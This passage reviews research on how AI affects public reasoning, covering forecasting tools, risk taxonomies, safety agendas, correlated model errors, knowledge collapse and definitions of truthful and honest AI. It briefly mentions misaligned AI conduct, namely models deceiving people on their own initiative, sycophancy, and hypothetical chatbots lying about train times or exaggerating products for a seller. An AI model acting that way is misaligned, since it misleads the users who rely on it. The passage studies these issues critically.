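Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under the option the leader rejected. Testing systems on crises is even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested having systems predict pivotal historical events using only earlier data, but today's language models were trained on text about events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A fair test using that crisis would need a model trained only on text written before October 1962.

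Good forecasts help only if someone acts on them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three companies' AI systems, with the systems' reasoning, alongside forecasts from experts and Metaculus users. Officials can read these, but we can't tell from publication alone whether any of them made better decisions as a result. Researchers could test this by giving the forecasts to some randomly chosen officials and comparing their decisions with those of the others.

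Leaders may ignore a forecast because they don't want to change course. Of the harms in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, better forecasts could prevent those that are bigger or worse than expected, but would do much less to prevent those caused by willful indifference, where a company expects the harm and goes ahead anyway. A more accurate estimate of the risk also would not have removed the pressure on Uber's engineers to make their self-driving car look good.

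Less careful leaders can use forecasts too. For cybersecurity, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend techniques that are clearly defensive, but forecasting has no obviously defensive version. A forecast that helps one government avoid a war could help another choose the best moment to start one. Equal access to forecasts isn't always bad, though, because some conflicts begin when both sides overestimate their chances of winning.

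Much the same is true of competition between AI developers. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, in their 2022 forum post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, suggest that better forecasts could stop developers from rushing out of a mistaken belief that a competitor is ahead. But if the competitor really is ahead, an accurate forecast gives developers a reason to hurry.

The objection that forecasting is a general capability comes partly from the agenda's own supporters. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that work on a safety goal can make models more capable in general, which may help or harm safety. They want researchers to show that their work improves safety more than general abilities. Their checklist for spotting the problem includes whether a project advances "general prediction", and it's hard to see how forecasting research could avoid doing so. Hendrycks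 and Woodside list the same criticism, stated as the claim that prediction is the essence of intelligence. They reply that forecasting skill is only weakly related to IQ, and that much of the work is engineering around existing models.

Later results support the critics. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) presents forecasting as a test of finding information, modeling the world and judging under uncertainty, which are useful for almost anything. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Safety researchers who build a better forecasting system around a model may therefore gain only a few months' lead, and if they improve the model itself, they advance AI in general.

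Hendrycks and Woodside also recommended the area because few people were working on it, and they thought it was fairly far beyond the abilities of 2022 models. Several companies now sell AI forecasts, so the area is no longer so neglected or so far beyond current models. Questions that companies have less reason to study probably remain neglected, such as whether officials use forecasts sensibly and when a forecast makes them reckless.

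### What happened to "improved epistemics"

Hendrycks kept the idea in later work, which for a time also addressed the public's reasoning. He and Mazeika renamed the area "ML for Improving Epistemics" (ML stands for machine learning), called it tentative, and said it would be less worthwhile if it couldn't avoid advancing general capabilities. The intended users were still political leaders.

But their list of eight hazards also included "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation or highly persuasive AI makes humanity less rational, and "enfeeblement", in which people hand so much to machines that they lose know-how and the incentive to gain it. Both are close to what later researchers called epistemic risks.

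The proposed remedies don't fit these hazards very well. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest countering eroded epistemics by detecting dishonest AI and using machine learning to improve epistemics. A lie detector could catch some manipulation, but it would miss a persuasive argument that the AI treats as true. They don't explain how better forecasts for leaders would protect everyone else. They suggest countering enfeeblement with AI that has better values and is less inclined to seek power, which might leave people in charge without showing whether they were losing their skills.

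Later work still covered decision-making tools but gave eroded epistemics less prominence as a hazard. Hendrycks's online course on machine learning safety includes a unit on improved decision-making, which covers forecasting and brainstorming. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AI, so eroded epistemics no longer has its own category. Hendrycks's textbook still has a section on systemic safety, but it is in a chapter on the safety of single AI agents.

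## How often taxonomies and research agendas include epistemic harm

The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and his co-authors has no separate category for eroded epistemics, and we need to compare many lists of AI risks to find out how common that is. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, extracted 1,725 risks from them and sorted these into shared categories.

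How often these documents include epistemic harm depends on how broadly it is defined. Slattery and colleagues marked 56 of the 74 documents as covering at least one of five relevant categories: false information, pollution of the information ecosystem, disinformation and influence, overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency. But they marked only 12 as covering pollution of the information ecosystem, the category closest to collective epistemics.

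### Building the repository

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched a database of academic research and seven preprint servers. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records, which they screened using a program that learned from their screening decisions and showed them the most promising titles and abstracts first.

The reviewers planned to stop screening once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and three other conditions held. One condition was that the program had already shown them four papers they knew to be important. It had shown them only three because a bug had left the fourth several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a second model, which put that paper among its first two results. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

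The first version of *The AI Risk Repository*, from August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. By December 2025, experts and readers had recommended another 122 documents, 31 of which qualified for inclusion.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that cover only one category of risk, which would probably rule out Yang and colleagues' paper on epistemic risks. The counts therefore show how often general lists of AI risks include epistemic harm, not how much research on it exists.

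Slattery and colleagues classified the risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy sorts risks by who or what causes them (a human, an AI system or "Other"), whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy sorts them by type of harm into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

For the domains, Slattery and colleagues started from a list of language model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. They tried to fit 100 risks from the database into it and added categories for those that didn't fit. Weidinger's list had two kinds of misinformation harm: spreading false information, and causing material harm with it, for example in medicine or law. Neither covered damage to a society's shared knowledge as such. Slattery and colleagues added "pollution of information ecosystem and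 loss of consensus reality" after this first round.

### What the documents mention

Harms to people's reasoning are spread over at least six of the 24 subdomains:

| Subdomain | What it covers | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Wrong answers that a system gives by accident | 37% | 3% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Filter bubbles, general distrust and the loss of a shared reality | 16% | 1% |
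| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Deliberate propaganda and censorship, but also spying | 51% | 6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Trusting a system beyond its abilities, or depending on it emotionally | 33% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing over decisions, and thinking less critically as a result | 34% | 3% |
| Devaluation of human effort | Copyright and creative jobs, but also a more uniform culture | 32% | 2% |

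The first two rows make up the misinformation domain. It is the least common of the seven domains, appearing in 47% of documents, while the most common, AI system safety, appears in 78%. Part of this gap arises because Slattery and colleagues gave AI system safety six subdomains and misinformation only two, so a document has more chances to count towards AI system safety. But privacy and security also has only two subdomains, and it appears in 67% of documents.

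Homogenization is particularly easy to overlook. Slattery and colleagues mention it in their description of the last row, next to artists' loss of income, so a search of the database for misinformation would not find it. Counting the last row as epistemic harm would mostly mean counting complaints about copyright and jobs.

Documents that warn about false answers are only slightly more likely than others to consider damage to the information ecosystem. Of the 27 documents that Slattery and colleagues marked for false information, five (19%) are also marked for the ecosystem, compared with about 15% of the other documents.

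Ten of the 12 documents on the information ecosystem also mention loss of human agency, but only five are marked for false information. Some of the overlap with loss of human agency is unsurprising because these 12 documents are unusually broad, covering 12 subdomains on average, compared with eight for the whole collection. That breadth makes it more surprising that so few are marked for false information. The people who worry about wrong answers seem to be a largely different group from those who worry about a society's ability to tell what is true.

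Two large reviews in the collection illustrate the split. Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI is marked as covering all seven domains and 14 subdomains, including false information and overreliance but not the information ecosystem, disinformation or loss of agency. A 2025 study of systemic risks by Risto Uuk and colleagues is marked as covering 18 subdomains, including the three that Hagendorff's review lacks but not false information. (Uuk also worked on the repository.) The difference fits the reviews' subjects, because a single wrong answer is an ethical problem for whoever gave it but not a systemic risk.

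Widely cited documents are less likely than others to include the information ecosystem. Of the 20 with the most citations in November 2025, eight include false information and one includes the ecosystem. Of the remaining 54, 11 include the ecosystem. Older documents have had more time to collect citations, so this is a poor measure of current opinion. Still, a student who learned about AI risk from the best-known lists would have read much more about chatbots giving false information than about how relying on chatbots affects a society.

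### How coding hides diffuse harm

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks could go in several categories, but they put each one in the category that seemed most relevant. They also worked from each document's wording and tried not to guess what its authors meant. These rules are sensible for a database because they stop one risk from being counted several times, but they work badly for a harm that authors tend to mention as a consequence of something else.

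Slattery and colleagues mark Critch and Russell's taxonomy as covering only four of the 24 subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They don't mark it under misinformation or human-computer interaction, although it includes stories about an advice bot and an email helper. They extracted categories and subcategories of risk, so they didn't count the stories.

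The word "misinformation" from Critch and Russell's paper does appear in the repository, but under a different heading, competitive dynamics. Slattery and colleagues quote the paper's list of side effects that profit-seeking developers might allow, which includes misinformation, pollution and mental illness. They didn't record "Other" as the cause of any of the paper's risks, although its first type of harm is the one for which no single group is accountable.

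Slattery and colleagues similarly coded Weidinger's 2022 list, the starting point for the domain taxonomy. The list's description of misinformation harms says that false text from language models could "undermine society's shared epistemology", and Slattery and colleagues quote this passage to explain how they coded risks. Yet they marked the list as covering false information but not the information ecosystem, because it presents the wider damage only as a result of the false information.

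The coding also makes the change in Hendrycks's lists look bigger than it was. The 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika is marked for the information ecosystem because it lists eroded epistemics. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is not, although its section on persuasive AI warns of a polluted information ecosystem and the erosion of consensus reality, which is almost exactly the category's name. The repository counts this section as disinformation because it comes under malicious use.

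The explanation of the harm changed between the two papers. In the 2022 paper, humanity could become less rational without anyone intending it, whereas in the 2023 paper this mostly resulted from someone misusing AI. The change matters for research because researchers who expect misuse will look for ways to catch the people responsible.

If we moved Critch and Russell's taxonomy, the 2023 overview and Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 lists into the ecosystem category, it would contain 16 documents instead of 12, or 22% of the total. A handful of decisions would noticeably change the count, but the category would still be small.

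Other decisions could also have gone differently. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the others where necessary. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The 91% agreement they report is between two people deciding which articles to include from a trial set of 23.

The counts also don't measure how serious a harm is. The repository has no information on severity or likelihood, and a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter. Only 16% of documents also mention AI systems that work worse for some groups of people, but few would conclude that this problem hardly matters.

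### Risks with no clear cause

The causal taxonomy shows more directly how the information ecosystem differs from better-known problems:

| Subdomain | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Cause: "Other" | Intent: "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 32% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72% | 11% | 17% | 11% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 23% | 36% | 41% | 59% |
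| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% | 48% |
| All risks | 38% | 42% | 20% | 30% |

Documents nearly always attribute false information to the AI system and usually attribute disinformation to people who act on purpose. For the information ecosystem and loss of agency, the most common cause is "Other", and these two subdomains have the highest shares of "Other" causes.

It is easy to read too much into the 41% coded as "Other". That code covers risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI, but also risks whose cause the source left unclear, so a diffuse harm and a vaguely described one get the same code. The numbers are also small. The percentages for the information ecosystem fit a total of 22 risks, so 41% is only nine, and all nine are also coded "Other" for intent.

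Even so, the missing cause has practical consequences. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for risks caused by AI systems' actions, but they make no corresponding suggestion for "Other". They acknowledge that dividing causes into humans and AI simplifies a world in which many risks come from both together.

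Some harms may be missing from the causal taxonomy because they were described too vaguely. Slattery and colleagues could code only 86% of the risks by cause. They give "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example of a description too broad to use. Lasting damage to a society's reasoning would probably involve this kind of damage.

### From lists of risks to research agendas

Three of the 74 documents are broad surveys of technical research on AI safety, and the most recent has the widest coverage. Tom Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review and Jiaming Ji and colleagues' 2023 survey of alignment research have no marks for any of the six subdomains in the first table. The 2018 review has marks for security and AI system safety, and the 2023 survey's three marks are all for AI system safety. Usman Anwar and colleagues' 2024 survey of open problems with language models has 11 marks,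 including disinformation and overreliance. None of the three has a mark for false information or the information ecosystem.

These marks cover only risks, and a survey can recommend work on truthful models without listing false information as a risk. We need to read research agendas to see what researchers propose to study.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan sets aside structural risks, such as a gradual decline in public reasoning. It would still cover a mass deception campaign if a user asked a very capable model to run one and the harm was severe enough. It would also cover a model that deceived people on its own initiative.

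The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 29 governments, reviews evidence and isn't a research agenda, but several agendas draw on it. The repository marks its 2025 edition as covering disinformation and influence, but not misinformation or human-computer interaction. The 2026 edition discusses influence and manipulation as a form of misuse, and its chapter on systemic risks has a section on human autonomy, which covers the possible loss of critical thinking and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Dependence on AI has therefore entered the report within a year, although the section is mainly about effects on individuals.

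### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest recent agenda is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from leading AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. It covers only technical research and excludes research on AI policy, so any coverage of epistemic harm in it would show that technical agendas do not all omit the topic.

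The chapter on risk assessment includes epistemic harm. It calls predicting AI's effects on society a central goal, but one that is "greatly under-emphasized in current research", which it attributes to the effects lying partly in the future and involving whole systems. It recommends field studies of misinformation, polarization and education, among other subjects.

They also give an example of how researchers can notice a scattered harm early. An analysis of an online forum about ChatGPT found that posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists at major outlets reported on it. The method is promising, but it works only for harms that people notice in themselves, such as feeling lost without a chatbot. It would miss people who no longer come across good arguments against their own opinions, because they wouldn't notice the change.

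The section on truthfulness and honesty mentions epistemics by name, describing untrue statements from AI as a systemic risk to "human education and epistemics". It recommends research on changing the systems, either by training them on suitable data or by having them support their claims with references. These changes would reduce the number of false statements, but a chatbot could cite a source for every sentence and still leave out the same cause of a recession each time someone asked about it.

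Collective epistemics fits most obviously in the chapter on societal resilience. Resilience was a minor theme in the 2025 edition, but the contributors made it one of four main areas in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They begin the chapter by saying that AI's effects on education, political radicalization and other parts of society are hard to study, and they make understanding these "diffuse downstream impacts" a priority.

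The chapter's three sections are more specific, and public reasoning mostly drops out of them:

- **Monitoring** covers AI companies' internal use of their own models, the chips and cloud services that AI runs on, risky or vulnerable users, overall patterns of use, and ways to trace AI-generated content and models. The contributors describe tracing content as a principal defense against deepfakes and misinformation.
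- **Incident response** covers preparation for attacks, defensive uses of AI, shared reporting of incidents, and institutions that can recover from disruption. It also includes AI literacy, which the contributors say should help the public avoid manipulation through propaganda, scams and fake content.
- **Infrastructure for AI agents** covers ways to identify agents, the rules by which they deal with one another, and institutions that could prevent the gradual disempowerment of humans.

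AI literacy comes closest to addressing public reasoning, but the contributors treat it as protection against deliberate deception. Labels on AI-generated content are similarly limited, because they show where a text came from but not whether millions of other people have just read the same argument. Studies of overall patterns of use could reveal such repetition. The contributors recommend these studies for learning about AI's effects in general, but don't mention repetition or the public's ability to correct mistakes.

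The agendas and the *International AI Safety Report* therefore differ quite a lot in what they include:

| Document | Relevant content | Treatment of the public's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Forecasts and advice for leaders; models that express their uncertainty | No research proposed |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Severe deception by users or by misaligned systems | Excluded as a structural risk |
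| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Manipulation, loss of critical thinking, too much trust in AI | Reviews evidence, mainly about individuals |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Truthfulness, sycophancy, tracing of AI content, AI literacy, effects on society | Field studies of misinformation, polarization and education |

Technical agendas often address epistemic harms such as false statements and deliberate manipulation, and dependence on AI is gaining attention. But they lack a research problem about society as a whole, such as how to measure whether a population is getting better or worse at correcting its errors. The Singapore Consensus comes closest with its field studies, but its methods for testing and monitoring AI systems are far more detailed than its methods for studying the people who use them.

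The difference could affect which projects get funded. To help guide research funding, the Singapore contributors also grouped their priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, openly released models, and loss of control. They put sycophancy under mental health and consumer protection, as a danger to users whose harmful beliefs a chatbot reinforces. A funder working from this list could easily justify a study of whether chatbots encourage delusions, but a study of whether newspapers, voters or juries had become worse at catching mistakes wouldn't clearly belong in any of the seven areas.

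## Why testing one model at a time misses diffuse harm

It would matter less that research agendas leave out the public's reasoning if ordinary safety tests caught the harm anyway. The argument that they don't has three premises:

1. Safety tests score a model's outputs, usually one answer or one conversation at a time.
2. Some harms depend on how many people use a model, how similar their other sources are and how long they keep using it.
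3. All of these can change while the model's outputs stay the same.

If so, a model can pass every test while the harm grows.

Testing is already somewhat broader than the first premise suggests. Testers also hold long conversations with models, and often have a second model play the user. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, go further and check how much of the range of valid answers and explanations a model offers. They find that leading models often give the same few standard answers when many others would be valid. So testing a single model can show that it gives everyone much the same answer, but not whether people also hear other answers elsewhere.

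Simulations could capture some of the harm that single-model tests miss. For example, the developers of Critch and Russell's fictional advice bot could have simulated groups of friends using it over a year. But simulated users are usually language models too. If they tend to react alike, a thousand of them are much less informative than a thousand people, and only a comparison with real groups of friends would show whether they also quit their jobs together.

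The second and third premises are true of some harms more than others. If a harm is the sum of many small effects, each user is slightly affected, and a large enough trial will detect it. But some harms arise only because many people get the same answer, and a trial that examines users separately could miss these however large it was. The argument shows that passing a test is only weak evidence that a model causes no diffuse harm. It doesn't show that such harm is happening.

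### Hypothetical example 1: small shifts

Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions on some issue by 1 point on a 100-point scale, where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The developer gives the chatbot to one random group and not to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² people, or roughly 9,800. With 500 people per group, the developer could reliably detect only shifts of about 4.4 points or more.

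Suppose 100 million people use the chatbot and their opinions follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint. About 1.6% of them start within a point of the midpoint, on the side the chatbot pushes them away from, so the shift moves about 1.6 million people across it. If all 100 million voted in a referendum, this would change the margin by 3.2 percentage points.

The example assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. If half the population used a chatbot that pushed equally hard the other way, the total would hardly change. The trial would also need fewer people if the developer asked for everyone's opinion beforehand. If these answers had a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, about 1,900 people per group would be enough. So this kind of harm is difficult but possible to detect. Persuasion experiments are needed to find out how far real chatbots move opinions.

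### Hypothetical example 2: shared errors

Suppose 1,000 people make a judgment with help from the same chatbot, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated forecasters, their judgments are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent ones. Asking a million more people would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10.

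This is how better individual accuracy can coexist with worse collective accuracy. Imagine a town that regularly asks 1,000 residents to estimate the cost of a building project and uses the average:

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one resident | $20 million | $10 million |
| Correlation between residents' errors | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Equivalent number of independent estimates | 91 | 10 |
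| Typical error of the average | $2.1 million | $3.2 million |

The typical error of the average is one resident's typical error divided by the square root of the equivalent number of independent estimates. A test of the chatbot would show that it halves people's errors, which benefits anyone deciding alone. The town is worse off because the residents' mistakes no longer cancel out. But at the same correlation, the average would improve if the chatbot brought each resident's error below about $6.6 million. The loss matters only where people pool their judgments, as in votes, markets and public debate.

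### How far models share errors

The correlation in the example is low compared with those between AI models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

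Kohli estimated that hard questions, which even unrelated models can get wrong, explained only about 7% of the gap. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that are hard only for models. He also estimated that ten people's answers to the same questions were worth almost six independent ones, so people share errors too, but less than models do.

Using models from different companies didn't make their errors much less correlated, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the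 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers. If this continues, the models a society uses may become more similar as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, though, and careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too. In theory, similar rankings can even benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose between them.

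Whether adding models helps depends on which ones are added. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent judges and still did better as a group than any single combination. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) replaced one or two of the most accurate models in small panels with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Testing each model separately would have favored the models they removed, but the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

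### Similarity in what people write

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity*, tested whether similar suggestions make people's own work more alike. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group had no AI, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know about the groups, rated the stories. Stories in the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. The least creative writers improved most, and the most creative hardly changed.

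The stories also became more alike. Their similarity to the rest of their group, measured on a 100-point scale, rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but each is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical unaided stories. All the ideas came from one model, and each person wrote only one story, so the experiment can't show what happens when people use various models for years.

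Using several models may not restore much variety. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both began "Elevate your iPhone with our". Wenger and Kenett's 2025 study of creative tasks found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

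However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was one of the least varied of 12 topics for metaphors, so the river example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are. They also got more varied answers by changing the prompt. That is an easy fix for people who know they need it, but a pupil who sees one good metaphor has no reason to ask for a more unusual one.

*Technohybridism* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model that favored one side of a debate changed both what people wrote and the opinions they later reported, and in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation: people who write with AI spend less time searching memory for ideas and more time judging and developing the ones on the screen. *Technohybridism* notes that most such studies cover a single session or a limited sample,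 so they don't show how long the changes last.

Two assistants with different roles might make writers' ideas more varied again. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this by comparing writers who have no AI, one general assistant, or two specialized ones. The experiment measures both the quality of each text and the variety of ideas across all the writers, so it can detect a loss of variety that no single text would show.

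Some findings are hard to reconcile with a steady narrowing in what models say. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics and split them into 70 million claims. Models from 2025 made substantially more varied claims than models from late 2022. But every system still offered less variety than the first 40 Google results, and larger models offered less than smaller ones. The method counts distinct claims whether or not they are true, so some of the smaller models' variety may be error. It also measures variety within each model's answers, so it could miss models growing more alike even as each becomes more varied.

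In art, AI may have widened the range of ideas. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that people who used AI image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. A small group of users supplied most of the new ideas at first, but a wider range of people contributed after open-source tools appeared. Artists who want to be original probably use AI differently from people who want to finish a story. The users of image generators had also chosen to use AI, whereas Doshi and Hauser assigned access at random.

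### Feedback loops and knowledge collapse

The feedback loop between models and their users can run even without retraining, because some models search the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on the answer. A chatbot that later finds the article will be reading essentially its own answer. Software that detects AI-generated text wouldn't flag it, because a person wrote every word. Journalists who all consult the same top Google results create a similar loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

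Researchers use "knowledge collapse" for two different outcomes of such loops. Peterson, whose definition *Narrowing the Horizon* quotes, means a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in their economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, mean the eventual disappearance of a community's general knowledge.

Their model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient, and also adds a little to what medicine as a whole knows. The doctor bears the full cost of the effort, but most of the benefit to medicine goes to others. If an AI system supplies a good diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the contribution to medicine is lost. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of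 the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a simple equation:

next period's knowledge = (1 − δ) × current knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of general knowledge lost or outdated each period, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. If effort halves and stays there, general knowledge eventually halves too. But general knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, so as it declines, people try even less. If people cut their effort sharply in response to AI, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the only stable outcome is the collapse of general knowledge. More accurate AI therefore helps society up to a point and then harms it, even though each person who relies on AI decides sensibly.

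Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that making AI advice deliberately less precise could be worthwhile, but Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, which seems a much easier policy to defend.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. Doctors might keep thinking hard out of professional pride, or spend the time they save on new problems and so add to general knowledge. They also object to the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with an extension in which AI produces some. Knowledge can still fall to a low level in this version, but not to zero, and the result requires that AI can't fully replace human learning. That condition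 seems less likely to hold as AI contributes more to science. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the simplification that each generation is identical and leaves before the next arrives. Real communities include older people who can pass on what they know.

The evidence is only suggestive. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead leave no public answer for others to find. But programmers may be reasoning just as much in private chats and company documents, where the knowledge still exists but is harder for outsiders to see.

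Other models suggest that the outcome depends on how people use AI and how many systems there are. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which a generative AI system becomes less useful as more people rely on it, and society can end up worse off than before AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. It also finds that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning. Testing the global system's answers on the day of its release would reveal neither problem.

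### Making a system respond to its own scale

Critch and Russell use the term "scope sensitivity" for their proposal that AI systems act more cautiously when many copies are running. A bot can persuade one person to take a relaxing lunchtime walk in Central Park, but if a million copies each persuade someone to go at the same time, the park will be overcrowded.

Suppose the park has room for 20,000 extra visitors and a million people ask for suggestions. The copies could avoid overcrowding it by each recommending it with a probability of 2%. But if ten million people ask, 200,000 will turn up at that rate, so each copy needs to know roughly how many people are asking. Critch and Russell propose that copies communicate at least a little, perhaps through human overseers who limit the size of a trial.

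That is difficult even in their own story, where nobody can count the copies of the advice bot because people can download it and use it offline. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers could count its copies and estimate from usage data how often they give the same advice, but it still wouldn't know what competitors' chatbots were recommending. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so the park could fill up even if every company counted its own copies perfectly.

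A system would also have to identify which answers it can safely vary. Suggestions for lunch can differ from person to person, but two patients with the same condition may both need the same dose of the same drug. Whoever decides which users get which advice gains some power over the whole population, and users may not notice or want this.

Random variation also doesn't remove shared errors. In the building example, the chatbot could add a different random amount to each resident's estimate. The errors would be less correlated, but the average would be about as wrong as before, because every estimate would still contain the chatbot's original mistake. The town would need estimates based on different evidence or methods, and giving a model information about how many copies of it there are isn't enough to produce them.

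## What truthfulness research measures and what it leaves out

Tests of single answers can miss harm to a society, but they are well suited to checking whether AI systems tell people the truth, which matters a great deal to public knowledge. Researchers distinguish four properties. A system is truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, honest if it states only what it internally treats as true, accurate if what it treats as true is in fact true, and calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

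Suppose the last train leaves at 10:45, and a customer asks a bar's chatbot when that is:

| What the chatbot treats as true | What it tells the customer | Accurate? | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | 10:45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10:45 | 11:15, to sell another drink | Yes | No | No |
| 11:15, from an old timetable | 11:15 | No | Yes | No |
| 11:15, from an old timetable | 10:45, to get the customer to leave | No | No | Yes |

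Calibration can only be measured over many answers. If a chatbot gives ten departure times, says it is 90% sure of each and gets nine right, it is perfectly calibrated. But as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Truthful AI*, such a system may know which statement is false, so it can be calibrated without being honest or truthful. A chatbot that sincerely claims to be certain of all ten times and gets one wrong is honest but overconfident. One that says it is 50% sure of each and gets five right is calibrated but not very accurate.

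Honesty is also harder to define when a system is unsure. If the chatbot assigns 10:45 a probability of 60%, the customer might be asking for its best guess or for the probability of each possible time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists several such interpretations of a question, and each needs its own definition of honesty.

### A standard for what AI systems say

Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, because it is hard to find out what an arbitrary AI system believes. An honesty standard, which forbids a system from contradicting its beliefs, could also reward it for coming to believe useful falsehoods. Since nobody knows the whole truth, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized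 as such.

A sales bot might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar bots in the same position would describe the hats more truthfully or say they didn't know. Because the bot is judged against similar bots, a company can't excuse a falsehood by using a weak model, and the standard rises as AI improves. The comparison works badly if every seller has the same reason to let its bot exaggerate. It would also excuse mistakes that most current models make, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

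Certifying institutions would test a system against the standard before its release, and adjudicating institutions would later judge particular statements that someone had challenged. Evans and colleagues suggest checking mildly suspicious statements with cheap software and saving expert panels or juries for the hardest cases. Certifiers would also need a way to guarantee that a company released the system they had tested.

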